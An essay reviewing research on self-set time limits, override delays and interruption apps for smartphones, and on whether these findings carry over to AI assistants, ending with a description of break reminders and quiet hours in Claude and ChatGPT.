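The addiction scores are easier to improve than general well-being, partly because some of the questions are about behavior that a limit directly restricts. Someone whose phone shuts Instagram after half an hour will probably report fewer times when they used it longer than they intended. That is a benefit if the person wanted it, but it doesn't show whether they spent the evening better. People who had the limits did become more likely to think that their phone made their life better, whereas the bonus had no such effect.

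Across all the survey measures combined, both treatments benefited people who had shown an above-average interest in restricting their use two to three times as much as they benefited others. The same was true of people who had reported more signs of addiction at the start. This is a good reason to leave the choice of a limit to the user.

The harm from temptation also looks modest in dollar terms. Allcott and colleagues put it at about 22 cents a day, or $4.62 over three weeks, which is close to the $4.20 people would forgo to keep the limits. In the chat example, the first minutes past the planned hour do the person very little harm, and much social media use seems similar. People gave up 39% of their time on the six apps for only $2.50 an hour. The economists add in their 2026 brief that people can use a service more than they would like and still get a lot of value from it.

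### What happens when people cut down further

Several trials have tested larger reductions than most people would choose for themselves. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (2025), Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues asked 467 people to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks with the app Freedom. Average screen time fell from 314 to 161 minutes a day, then rose to 265 after the block ended. Well-being, mental health and sustained attention all improved.

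Many participants could not or would not keep to such a strict rule. According to Texas McCombs' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*, only 57% installed the app, and only a quarter stayed offline for the full two weeks. Ferdinand notes in an article about the trial that people who kept the block for at least ten days already had better mental health and attention than the others before the block started, so their good results can't simply be credited to it. Participants also knew that the study was about smartphone use, which may have affected how they behaved.

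*Smartphone screen time reduction improves mental health* (Pieh, Humer and colleagues, 2025) also found improvements in depressive symptoms, sleep quality, stress and well-being among people who reduced their screen time. But their screen time later returned to its original level, according to a summary in the German magazine sportärztezeitung.

*Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) pooled ten randomised trials of limiting or giving up social media, with 1,491 participants in total. Depressive symptoms fell by 0.25 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.41). The effect is small, but more encouraging than the result for Allcott and colleagues' limits. The difference may be partly due to how much people cut down. It may also reflect expectations, since participants in these trials know when they are cutting down.

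People may not need to give up their smartphones completely to benefit. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a week-long German trial that asked some people to stop using their smartphones and others to use them for an hour less each day. Both groups reported more life satisfaction and less anxiety and depression than a control group. Four months later, the benefits were stronger and more stable among those who had only cut down. But the trial relied on participants' estimates of their own phone use, which are unreliable.

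Some reviews of treatments for digital addiction report effects several times larger than any of these. *Effectiveness of Interventions for Internet, Smartphone, and Gaming Addictions* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) combined 29 meta-analyses and found that symptoms fell by an average of 1.44 standard deviations. This figure is based on scores from addiction questionnaires and mostly concerns therapy, counselling and exercise for people whose use was already excessive. It provides very little evidence about what an ordinary user would gain from an app limit. The results also varied widely (I² = 95%), and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as generally low.

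An earlier umbrella review, *Interventions for Digital Addiction* (2025), reached a similar judgement about the quality of the research. It covered five meta-analyses and 21 links between a treatment and an outcome. The evidence was weak for 19 links, and the other two showed no effect.

### Why so few people use the limits they already have

Most phones now include some way to limit use, but few people rely on it. *Assessment of the Popularity and Perceived Effectiveness of Smartphone Tools* found that 263 of 1,989 people (13%) had used a tool to limit their daily phone use. Only 29 of those 263 used it frequently, and 39 considered it effective. Even fewer people (9%) had used app blockers. By contrast, 35% had tried tools for better sleep, and more than two-thirds of those people used them frequently.

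At the start of Allcott and colleagues' experiment, too, only 5% of people reported using an app to limit their phone use. The economists excluded that 5% from the rest of the study, so the 89% who later set limits had not already been doing so. Allcott and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the gap. People may not know about existing tools, or may find them too easy to evade. The time they lose may not be valuable enough to justify the trouble. Phone Dashboard may also have suited people better than the commercial products, or the experiment may have attracted people unusually interested in limits.

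The experiment also gave people a lot of help. A survey explained how to set limits and asked participants how many minutes a day they wanted to spend on each of the six apps. The researchers then encouraged them to enter those numbers in Phone Dashboard. Another survey repeated these steps three weeks later. Allcott and colleagues expect that the feature would have had a smaller effect without this guidance, so 22 minutes is probably too high an estimate for a setting that users have to find on their own.

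The economists give other reasons their estimates could be too high or too low. The experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, when 88% of participants said they were using their phones more than usual, although the effects of the limits stayed fairly stable as conditions changed. Participants were younger, better educated and more likely to be women than American adults in general. Adjusting for such differences raised the economists' estimate of how much phone use results from temptation. Short videos have also become much more popular since 2020, so people may now face stronger temptation than the participants did.

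In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues suggest that governments could require platforms and phone makers either to prompt people regularly to consider a limit or to set a default limit that people could change or turn off. Regular prompts would be close to what the experiment tested, but a default limit would not, because participants chose all their limits themselves after thinking about how much time they wanted to spend.

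## How hard should a limit be to override?

The participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment often asked for more time when they reached a limit, so they cut their phone use by much less than they had planned. Stricter limits would have held them closer to their plans. That would have helped someone who was giving in to temptation, but a limit that nobody can override also stops someone who has a good reason to stay on that they could not have foreseen.

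### What a strict limit costs on a busy night

In the chat example, a person plans to chat with an assistant for 60 minutes but is tempted to stay for 80, which leaves them 20 units worse off. Suppose that on some nights they need the assistant for longer, perhaps to finish a job application. On these busy nights, x minutes are worth u(x) = 9x − 0.05x² units to them. An additional minute is worth 9 − 0.1x units, which falls to zero at 90 minutes, when the total value is 405 units.

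A hard limit of 60 minutes leaves the user with 360 units, 45 fewer than the 405 they would get by stopping at 90 minutes. With no limit, temptation (γ = 2) keeps them going for 110 minutes, which is worth 385 units, so they lose 20. Without a limit they also lose 20 units on an ordinary night, because they overshoot by 20 minutes then too.

Let p be the share of nights that are busy. With the hard limit, the user loses nothing on ordinary nights and 45 units on busy ones, an average of 45p per night. The hard limit is better than no limit only if 45p < 20, that is, if fewer than four nights in nine are busy. The person with a one-hour task to finish in Laibson's example faced a similar choice between commitment and flexibility.

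They could also choose a looser hard limit. If one night in three is busy, a 70-minute limit is 10 minutes too long on ordinary nights, a loss of 5 units, and 20 minutes too short on busy ones, a loss of 20. The average loss is 10 units, compared with 15 for the 60-minute limit. But to choose well, the person has to know how often busy nights will come, and people often predict their own weeks badly, as the gym members in Carrera and colleagues' study did.

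An override delay can avoid this guesswork. Suppose the app stops the person at 60 minutes and immediately asks how many more minutes they want, but makes them wait 15 minutes before they can use them. If temptation doesn't affect choices about use that far ahead, they will decide as they would have when planning, asking for nothing on an ordinary night and 30 minutes on a busy one. The only drawback is then the nuisance of waiting on busy nights, which might amount to 5 units.

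If the temptation outlasts the delay, the person asks for as many extra minutes as they would have taken without a limit. They lose the usual 20 units, plus 5 for the wait. The table shows the units lost under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Ordinary night | Busy night | Average if one night in three is busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Hard limit of 60 minutes | 0 | 45 | 15 |
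| Hard limit of 70 minutes | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| 60 minutes with a delay that outlasts the temptation | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 60 minutes with a delay that is too short | 25 | 25 | 25 |

A real delay would probably outlast the temptation only on some nights. With these numbers, it would have to do so on about two nights in three to beat the 70-minute hard limit. A longer delay is more likely to outlast the temptation, but it also does more harm on a busy night, and a delay that lasts until morning is a hard limit. The best length depends on how quickly temptation fades, which nobody can work out from the model.

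### The test built into Phone Dashboard

In their experiment, Allcott and colleagues randomly divided the people who had the limit feature into five groups. In four groups, people who reached a limit could get more time after a wait of 0, 2, 5 or 20 minutes, depending on the group. In the fifth, they could not get more time that day. Those who could override a limit saw how long they would have to wait, then entered the number of extra minutes they wanted. This is close to the arrangement in the example.

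If temptation fades within a few minutes, people with a short delay should have kept to their limits almost as well as people with a long one. Allcott and colleagues could also compare how much money people in each group would give up to keep the feature. But their published results on phone use combine all five groups. They planned to examine the delays in a separate paper with Maxted and Meyer, and do not seem to have published any results from it yet.

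Allcott and colleagues report in their online appendix that between 93% and 95% of each group completed the final survey, with no significant difference between the groups. Strict limits therefore did not lead people to drop out of the experiment, but this is weak evidence that people will tolerate them, because participants could raise or remove their limits and still stay in the study.

The 16% reduction in use is thus an average over rules ranging from an override with no wait to no override at all, so we can't tell from it which rule works best. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues recommend that measures against overuse leave people as much flexibility as possible, which would favour a delay over a hard limit if the two worked about equally well.

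### Delays of a few seconds

There is more evidence about much shorter delays that come before people start using an app. Most of it comes from one sec, a phone app that interrupts people when they open apps they have chosen to restrict. It shows a message, makes them wait a few seconds, and then asks whether they still want to open the app.

*Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) followed 280 users for six weeks. On average, users turned back 36% of the time when one sec interrupted them. By the end, they were also trying to open the restricted apps 37% less often than in the first week. Grüning and colleagues combine the two effects and report that actual openings fell by 57%. Afterwards, users said they spent less time on these apps and were more satisfied with how they used them.

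If attempts fall by 37% and people abandon 36% of the rest, the remaining openings equal 0.63 × 0.64, or about 40%, of the attempts made in the first week. The reported 57% therefore seems to compare openings at the end with attempts at the start. That comparison would count every abandoned attempt as an opening that one sec prevented, but some of those people may have tried again a minute later and opened the app.

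Grüning and colleagues also compared these users with their own first week on one sec rather than with a control group, so some of the fall might have happened anyway, as in the before-and-after studies of other tools. But one sec was already running in the first week, so the 37% excludes any immediate drop in attempts. One of the three researchers, Frederik Riedel, developed the app and has an interest in its success.

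Their online experiment is better evidence about why one sec works. They showed 500 people social media videos and tested the app's three features separately against a control. Offering people a way to turn back had the strongest effect. The delay also reduced the number of videos they watched, but the message asking them to think about whether to watch did not.

This suggests that a delay of a few seconds helps for a different reason than a delay of fifteen minutes would. Six seconds, the default in one sec, is probably too short for a strong temptation to fade. But people often open an app without having decided to, and a pause with an easy way to back out may be enough for them. It may not be enough for someone who reaches a limit in the middle of a conversation they are enjoying.

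*A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* (Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues, 2024) covers a longer period, using past records from 1,039 existing one sec users over an average of 13.4 weeks. Riedel was again a co-author. Attempts to open restricted apps fell steeply for about three weeks and then levelled off. People abandoned 33% of attempts overall, but did so less often as time went on.

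Haliburton and colleagues think people had stopped opening apps absent-mindedly, so more of the remaining attempts were deliberate. Several users described it this way. Another said they had got used to the wait after a couple of months and it no longer stopped them as much. Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell from the records which matters more. The records also come only from people who still had one sec installed when the researchers asked for volunteers. Anyone who had deleted it in annoyance is missing, so the long-run results look better than they would for everyone who installs it.

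### Comparing reflection, planning and waiting

The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) compares three kinds of interruption. The authority recorded the social media use of 269 teenagers aged 13 to 17 for two weeks without interrupting it, then randomly assigned them to one of three versions of one sec for four weeks. Riedel and Grüning collaborated on the trial. The authority chose the rules, so these were not self-set limits, and the results may not hold for adults.

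The reflection group had to say why they were opening an app and how they felt, but only on every fifth attempt. The planning group had to choose a time limit of up to 45 minutes for each visit. The waiting group had to take a deep breath and wait six seconds each time. People in all three groups could choose not to open the app.

Daily social media use fell by 31% in the planning group and 36% in the waiting group. The reflection group's use fell by about 7%, which was not statistically significant. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, a preprint about the same trial, reports reductions of 34% for planning and 38% for waiting, and also no significant change from reflection.

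Every group in the trial was interrupted, so these are comparisons with the two weeks before. Comparing the randomly assigned groups with each other is safer, since a change in the weather or the school calendar would affect all of them. The authority's estimates imply that planning reduced use by about 26% relative to reflection, and waiting by about 31%. These differences do not show that reflection is useless, because the reflection group saw its questions only a fifth as often as the other groups saw their prompts.

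The waiting group opened social media 59% less often but stayed 40% longer each time. The planning group opened it 38% less often and stayed 27% longer. A delay at the start evidently makes people visit less often but does nothing to end a visit. Some teenagers may also have stayed longer because they knew they would have to wait again if they came back.

With both methods, the teenagers' well-being, sense of connection and satisfaction with social media stayed about the same, although the waiting group had a slightly weaker sense that they were overusing it. In both groups, the time between the last use at night and the first in the morning grew by about 15 minutes. This leaves more time for sleep, but the authority did not measure sleep.

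The delays annoyed some participants, especially when they wanted to answer a friend quickly. One called it "stressful that I could not access [social media] faster". But only 10% of the waiting group and 5% of the planning group described the experience as negative. Few dropped out, but everyone who finished received a gift card worth 400 kroner (about €54), so the trial shows little about how many would have kept the delays voluntarily.

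### What people do when they reach their own limit

The planning group also provides some evidence about limits that people set just before they start. When the chosen time ran out, the app asked whether they wanted to stop. To continue, they had to do a small task, such as waiting six seconds or tracing a pattern, and then choose a new limit. They stopped 43.5% of the time, whereas they turned back only 22.5% of the time when the app first asked them to choose a limit.

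The higher figure is encouraging for soft limits, because continuing took very little effort. But after several minutes on TikTok, some people would have stopped without being asked, and the figure doesn't show how many. Participants also reached the limit in only about one visit in ten, and on average they used 27% of the time they had allowed themselves.

Another app, Wellspent, lets people set time limits for the social media apps they find most troublesome. When they reach a limit, it shows a full-screen message encouraging them to stop. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* reports a randomised trial in which people with Wellspent spent significantly less time on those apps than the control group did. They also reported fewer problems with their smartphone use overall, but no significant improvement in their confidence that they could manage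 it (self-efficacy).

*Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* describes a similar result for MyTime, which shows people how long they have spent on each app and reminds them of their goals. In a randomised trial with college students, MyTime reduced daily use. These results suggest that reminders can work without enforcement, but they may not work for long. In Vu and Tagliabue's small trial of iPhone limits that were easy to dismiss, people began to return to their old pattern of use after a few days.

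### Why people abandon strict tools

Stricter tools generally reduce use more for as long as people keep using them. The clearest figures come from HabitLab, a browser extension for people who want to spend less time on certain websites. In *Not Now, Ask Later*, Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2021) asked experienced users to rate its interruptions as easy, medium or hard. An easy one might show a timer at the top of the page, while a hard one might close the page after a countdown. HabitLab then randomly chose an interruption, or none, each time one of 14,834 users visited Facebook.

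| Interruption | Median length of a Facebook visit |
|---|---|
| None | 199 seconds |
| Easy | 185 seconds |
| Medium | 161 seconds |
| Hard | 135 seconds |

Hard interruptions shortened the typical visit by about a third, compared with 7% for easy ones. These figures cover only single visits, and someone whose page has closed can open it again. Still, the difference is what one would expect if strictness matters.

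When Kovacs and colleagues let people choose the level, most started with a difficult setting and then moved to easier ones. More than half eventually chose no interruptions but kept HabitLab installed. These people had found the extension on their own and weren't paid, so they had probably wanted help when they installed it.

Kovacs and colleagues then let people save their choice of how strict HabitLab should be. Each time HabitLab prompted them to choose, they could keep their answer for an hour, a day or a week, or be prompted again on their next visit. The most popular combination was no interruption now and another prompt next time, and many people chose it repeatedly.

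Kovacs and colleagues conclude that these people expected to return to stricter settings soon, though they rarely did. Economists would call them naive about their next visit. Some may have just liked having the option, since answering takes only a moment. Either way, asking them each time did not get them to return to stricter settings.

A tool can drive people away by asking too many questions as well as by restricting them too much. Another HabitLab experiment varied how often people had to choose a level. Very frequent questions led more people to give up the extension, while occasional ones helped to keep them.

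Researchers have tried to find a level between these extremes. Kim and colleagues built GoalKeeper, which let people set a daily time goal and locked them out of their phone for increasingly long periods if they exceeded it. Lukoff and colleagues cite it as evidence that stronger enforcement generally reduces screen time more, but warn that strict tools often frustrate people into abandoning them. Haliburton and colleagues report that light restrictions best balanced effectiveness with a tolerable experience in Kim and colleagues' study.

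Some people want both kinds of tool at different times. Haliburton and colleagues found that 27% of one sec users had at least one gap of more than two days in their records, most often starting on a Friday and ending on a Sunday. They interpret these gaps as breaks from one sec, and some people said they switched it off for holidays. But one sec only records when it interrupts an attempt to open an app, so a gap could also mean that someone stayed off Instagram for the weekend.

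Attempts to open the restricted apps rose sharply just before a gap. If these gaps were breaks from one sec, this suggests that many people switched it off on impulse. Their use was high when they came back, but fell again within hours. A short break may do little lasting harm if people return, though the study could not include those who never did.

Lukoff and colleagues tested an even softer arrangement with SwitchTube, an Android app for watching YouTube videos. Its Focus mode hid recommendations and turned off autoplay, while its Explore mode kept both and filled searches with popular videos. The 46 participants, who all wanted to change how they used YouTube, tried each mode for a week. In the third week, they could switch between the modes whenever they liked.

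Participants rated the switchable version highest for control, satisfaction and how well it served their goals. On a seven-point scale, its typical score for control was 5.4, compared with 5.0 for Focus and 4.1 for Explore. But its advantage over Focus was statistically significant only for satisfaction. Participants also always used the switchable version last, so familiarity may have improved its ratings, and Explore was designed to be distracting.

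Hiding recommendations did not reduce viewing time. People spent a median of 145 minutes a week in Focus, 117 in Explore and 107 in the switchable version. This may matter less than it seems, because many people did not mainly want to watch less. In an earlier survey of 606 YouTube users by Lukoff and colleagues, 37% of the goals people mentioned were about spending less time, while 51% were about watching more of some things or less of others. A hard time limit would not help people change what they watch, and it might block the videos they wanted to see more of.

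SwitchTube couldn't hold anyone to a choice, but people could start in Focus and avoid the recommendations. Lukoff and colleagues think this is why it helped. People who are good at self-control tend to stay away from temptations instead of resisting them once they appear. A soft limit may therefore work better if it removes the temptation in advance than if it interrupts someone who is already enjoying themselves.

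HabitLab users could loosen their restrictions during the visit they were trying to restrict, while Phone Dashboard users had to wait until the next day. This is another difference that may explain why Phone Dashboard users kept their restrictions longer, with most keeping a binding limit to the end. But the two groups had joined for different reasons, and Phone Dashboard users had more help setting their limits, so the next-day rule may not account for the whole difference. Like the override delay in the example, the rule prevents people from changing a limit to keep going tonight but leaves them free to decide that the limit was a mistake.

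## Do findings about phones carry over to AI assistants?

No trial seems to have tested self-set limits on an AI assistant, so the closest evidence comes from trials of phone limits. Those results apply to assistants only if people use assistants more than they want to, and if spending less time on them would also reduce the use they regret.

### Do people use assistants more than they want to?

The most direct evidence comes from a small study, *LLMs as Oracles*, in which Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked 52 Americans to upload their ChatGPT or Claude histories and showed them an analysis of how they had used AI. When asked how this compared with their ideal, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said the amount was about right, and 4 said less than they would like. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant "about right" and 7 meant "much more than they want", the average answer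 was 4.6. Many participants would like to cut down, but the average gap between actual and ideal use was small. The scale doesn't translate into minutes, so we can't compare this gap with how much Allcott and colleagues' participants wanted to reduce their Facebook use.

These 52 people were not typical users. Cheng and colleagues accepted only people who regularly brought personal questions to an assistant, about 15% of those who started the screening survey. Most of those accepted did not finish the study. Participants also seem to have answered after learning how often they asked AI what to think or do, which had made some uncomfortable.

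Feeling dependent on an assistant is different from wanting to use it less. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly, and 74 of them (26%) agreed that they were dependent. These 74 were more enthusiastic about chatbots than the others, and they mostly disagreed with the statements that psychologists use to measure AI dependence. Some of them may have meant only that they would be worse off without chatbots, as many people would be without a car.

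Other people use AI more than they want to because they feel they have to. Hale (2026), in *Gen Z uses AI the way their grandparents smoked*, reports that students feel pressured to use it and that many would ban it if they could. One of Cheng and colleagues' participants knew they needed to use AI less but called it "kind of unavoidable" at work. A self-set limit helps people resist temptation, so it is a poor remedy for this pressure. A student who uses AI because their classmates do would still be competing with them after setting a limit, and might fall behind. They might prefer a rule that applied to the whole class.

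Some users do describe something closer to temptation. A questionnaire in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) includes questions about opening chatbots "even when I had no initial intention to use one" and losing sleep through excessive use. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes Reddit users who deliberately quit AI after it harmed their mental health or their ability to function. In *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, Noshin and Sultana (2026) found one user who wanted usage caps to be standard, and another whose case resembles that of Ulysses and his crew. This user had asked a friend to contact their family if they became too obsessed with ChatGPT, but threatened to block the friend for trying when that happened. By then the user had quit their job and seemed to be seriously ill, so they needed more help than a usage limit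 could give. Posts like these show that such problems exist but not how common they are.

### Heavy use, loneliness and dependence

The best-known experiment on the effects of chatbot use is a joint study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

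People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier and socialised less at the end of the study. They also scored higher on problematic use and on emotional dependence, which means feeling a need for the chatbot and distress when separated from it. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for people's scores at the start.

But the researchers randomised how people talked to ChatGPT and what they talked about, not how long they spent. Someone whose relationship ends during the second week may become lonelier and so chat more, and adjusting for their earlier scores wouldn't correct for this. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight drop in average loneliness over the four weeks could have been due to the season. It is also weak evidence about people who chat for hours, since participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and even the heaviest user averaged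 less than 28.

The comparisons between randomised groups are somewhat more informative. People who used voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, but this advantage faded among heavier users. The researchers adjusted these results for time spent, which the assignment itself affected (6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text), so they are less reliable than a direct comparison of the randomised groups. Personal topics left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than a free choice of topic. Among people who spent longer with ChatGPT, those assigned impersonal topics became more dependent, so dependence may not be limited to people who treat a chatbot as a friend.

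A more recent trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), randomised use itself, assigning 625 active ChatGPT users to give up all AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness relative to the shorter one (a regression coefficient of −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference persisted two weeks after people resumed using AI (−0.16, p = 0.02). During the break, the fourteen-day group also saw more people in person and spent more time socialising.

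About 84% of the participants used AI mostly for productivity, so they had not simply replaced an AI companion with human ones. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI, and asking for help may also lead to social conversation.

This study is better evidence that using assistants can make people lonelier than the OpenAI and MIT study is, though the p-values are not very small and participants knew which group they were in. But it did not test self-set limits, because the researchers chose the restriction and it was total. Someone who limits themselves to half an hour a day might give up only late-night chats about films and still ask the assistant all their spreadsheet questions.

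### What a minute of use means

Most of the apps that Allcott and colleagues studied are mainly for leisure, while assistants have a wider range of uses. In a survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, Pew Research Center found that 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work. A quarter or less of all adults used them for fun, and one in ten for emotional support. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance, information and writing accounted for about 77% of use.

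Even on phones, usage time is a crude measure of what people regret. *Dialogues with Digital Wisdom* (De Russis, Monge Roffarello and Scibetta, 2024) cites research in which people found habitual scrolling less meaningful than using the phone for a purpose, such as contacting a friend. The paper criticises usage timers for blocking an app for the rest of the day regardless of what the person is doing with it.

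The crudeness of a hard limit on total time would do more harm with an assistant. Someone who also uses the assistant for work or study will have more busy nights when the limit gets in the way. The limit could also cut them off from a confidant. The Reddit users in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* value assistants partly because they are available at any hour and don't judge. Someone upset at 11:40 pm may have nobody else awake to talk to.

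A time limit can also miss the use that people worry about. Milton and colleagues found that users who described themselves as dependent typically turned to chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for other users, but the two groups' sessions did not differ significantly in length. Someone who asks 25 one-minute questions a day, including what to order for lunch, stays within a half-hour limit, while a student who spends two hours working through a proof exceeds it. A short pause before each conversation, like the one that the app one sec adds, might suit the first person better than any daily time limit.

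There are also reasons to expect assistants to behave like social media. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) observe in *Brainrot* that assistants often end a long answer by offering to say more, and think this is meant to prolong the conversation. If they are right, the offer works a little like autoplay. Use also grows quickly, with messages per person roughly doubling every year in Cheng and colleagues' data. Habit may explain some of this growth, as it seemed to with the phone apps, but the assistants also became much more capable over the same period.

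The phone results therefore probably apply best to leisure chat, such as the conversation about the film. They are a much weaker guide for someone who uses the same assistant to earn a living.

### Limits on kinds of task

Much of the regret people express is about what they hand over to AI rather than how long they spend with it. When Cheng and colleagues asked 52 participants for one change they would make, the most common answer, given by 19, was to stop asking AI so often what to think or do. One participant asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" On personal questions, 22 preferred an assistant that leaned towards helping them reach their own conclusion, six preferred one that leaned towards telling them what to do, and the rest wanted an equal balance. Milton and colleagues quote a student who felt they learned less because AI did their schoolwork, and a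 programmer whose coding skills had begun "to atrophy" now that they mostly reviewed code.

Some experiments support these worries. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe Shen and Tamkin's experiment with 52 novice software engineers. Those who had AI help understood the code less well and were worse at reading and debugging it, and they did not save a significant amount of time. In a trial by Wiles and colleagues, almost 1,000 management consultants tried data-science tasks that were new to them. Those with AI did the tasks better but were less able to answer technical questions about the skills involved.

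These engineers and consultants failed to learn something new, which is different from losing a skill they already had. The clearest sign of loss comes from Budzyń and colleagues' study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. After working regularly with AI, the doctors did worse without it than they had before. But the study was observational, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the decline.

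A person who wants to keep or build a skill is in much the same position as a gym member. Writing an essay takes effort now, while the benefit comes months later, so present bias makes it tempting to have the assistant write it. The exercise trials may therefore be a better guide to a "make me try first" rule than the social media trials. If so, the rule could work, but people would probably overestimate how well they will keep it.

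To choose a sensible limit, people would also need to know what they delegate to AI, and many don't. Only 12 of Cheng and colleagues' 52 participants correctly named the way they used AI most often. Participants tended to underestimate how much they asked it for judgements and decisions, and to overestimate how much they asked it to help them think. An AI model sorted their messages into these categories, which participants may have understood differently, but 92% agreed that the resulting report was accurate. Users would probably set better limits if they saw such a report first.

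Chalkidis and Søgaard go further and argue for enforced quotas. They compare suggestions to take a break with the warnings on tobacco and betting products, which they think do little for people already addicted. They therefore think assistants should be able to shut down after a certain amount of time or certain kinds of content, using criteria based on the user's well-being. They point out that companies already cut off free users for hours for financial reasons, so the technical means exist.

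They propose quotas that somebody else would set, mainly to protect vulnerable people, although an app could enforce a user's own limit in the same way. They have not tested the idea, and they acknowledge that most of the studies behind it are surveys that cannot separate the effects of AI from problems people already had. They may also be too pessimistic about reminders. The teenagers in the Danish trial often stopped when their chosen time was up, though probably few of them were addicted.

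The research on skills gives little support to a time quota. Shen and Tamkin found the greatest harm among people who used AI passively, but a time quota would cut off a student questioning an explanation as readily as one copying an answer. Another of Chalkidis and Søgaard's proposals fits this research better, which is to train assistants to ask questions and leave part of the work to the user, much as Chen and Gero's designs do. A user could switch this behavior on for French homework and leave it off for tax forms.

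### Opening another assistant

A user who is locked out of ChatGPT at 11 pm can open Gemini instead, and many people already know more than one assistant. The Next Web (2026) reports from the same Pew survey that 49% of American adults use chatbots. It also lists the share of adults who have used each of seven products, from ChatGPT (44%) and Gemini (24%) to Character.ai (3%). These shares add up to 116%, more than twice 49%, so the average user has tried at least two. Some use several side by side. A Reddit user quoted by Noshin and Sultana had introduced other people to Claude and Gemini, and watched them paste answers from one assistant into another.

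When people limited their use of some phone apps, about half of the time they saved went to other apps. That share could be larger with assistants because they are closer substitutes. Gemini can discuss the same film as ChatGPT, whereas podcasts are not much like Instagram. But people may be less inclined to switch if the second assistant doesn't have access to their earlier conversations or is a weaker free version. The survey doesn't show how often people would switch when they reached a limit.

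Switching to another assistant matters most if the benefit comes from not using AI at all. Zhao and colleagues' participants had to give up every assistant, and some turned to other people for help. If they had given up only ChatGPT, many might have switched to Gemini.

A phone or browser tool can apply one time limit to several assistants at once, but it usually can't distinguish a request for a love letter from a request for a tax calculation. An assistant can do this only within its own conversations. People who want to limit their time may therefore do better with a phone or browser tool, while those who want to limit certain kinds of task need help from each assistant they use.

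A limit that is easy to get around may still help. People can get past the app one sec in a few seconds, yet they often turn back. Opening a second assistant and explaining everything again takes longer than that. To measure this effect, a trial would have to record every assistant its participants used, because if it counted only minutes in ChatGPT, a switch to Gemini would look like reduced use.

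## What can an assistant do today with a limit the user sets?

As of late 2026, an adult can set a usage limit in Claude and see a reminder when they reach it. Anyone who wants stricter enforcement has to install other software or ask the model to hold them to the limit, which a model on its own is badly equipped to do.

### What Claude and ChatGPT offer

Anthropic added break reminders and quiet hours to Claude in July 2026, and says neither is "a hard lock". For a break reminder, the user sets a daily amount of time. When they reach it, they can stop, snooze the reminder or dismiss it. For quiet hours, they pick days of the week and a start and end time for each. If they open Claude during those hours, they see a message that they set this time aside, with a "Continue" button.

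The settings cover the website, the desktop program and the phone app, so switching devices doesn't avoid the reminder. But users can edit or remove either setting at any time. Anthropic mentions no waiting period, whereas Phone Dashboard made people wait until the next day for a new limit to apply. As Anthropic describes it, the quiet-hours message appears when someone opens Claude, so it reaches the user who thinks of the film at 11:40 pm, but perhaps not one who started chatting at ten and has lost track of the time.

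The same dashboard shows users their most active day, peak hour, number of conversations, and share of use by topic, according to Anthropic's *See your monthly recap*. Someone choosing quiet hours could look up their peak hour first. But the topic breakdown doesn't show whether someone asked Claude to explain a contract or to decide whether they should sign it, and Cheng and colleagues' participants tended to underestimate the second kind of request.

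The recap also leaves out incognito chats, conversations that draw on health data, and work in Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's tools for programming and longer office tasks. A programmer might therefore see only a small part of their use. When Anthropic announced the dashboard, it did not yet show time spent, so users had to choose a daily limit without a figure from Claude for how much time they already spent there. Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* adds that even high-level summaries can reveal sensitive personal patterns, as Anthropic acknowledges.

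The dashboard has no setting for limiting particular kinds of task. It includes a question about what users want to keep doing themselves, and they can talk through their answer with Claude. But a user who answers "personal letters" can still set only quiet hours and a break reminder there, neither of which is specific to letters.

ChatGPT's break reminders are almost a year older and give adults less control. MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds Break Reminders and Mental Health Features to ChatGPT* describes "gentle reminders" about how long someone has been using the service, but mentions no way for users to choose when they appear. One reader commented that this was "about as effective as asking a 5 year old" whether they are ready to stop playing a video game. The Danish teenagers did often stop when a limit ran out, but unlike ChatGPT users, they had chosen the limit themselves a few minutes earlier.

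OpenAI's later additions are mainly for minors. In July 2026 the company expanded its protections for teenagers with break reminders, age prediction and stronger parental controls, as Priyadarshini reported in *ChatGPT will now remind teens to take breaks* (2026).

Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, has moved from reminding users to enforcing limits, again only for minors. In December 2024 it announced a notification for users who had spent an hour in one session. In late 2025 it capped open-ended chat for under-18s at two hours a day, and soon afterwards ended it for them.

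| Feature | Who sets it | What happens when it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude break reminder | The user | A reminder that the user can snooze or dismiss |
| Claude quiet hours | The user | A message with a "Continue" button |
| Claude plan allowance | Anthropic | No more use until it resets, unless the user pays |
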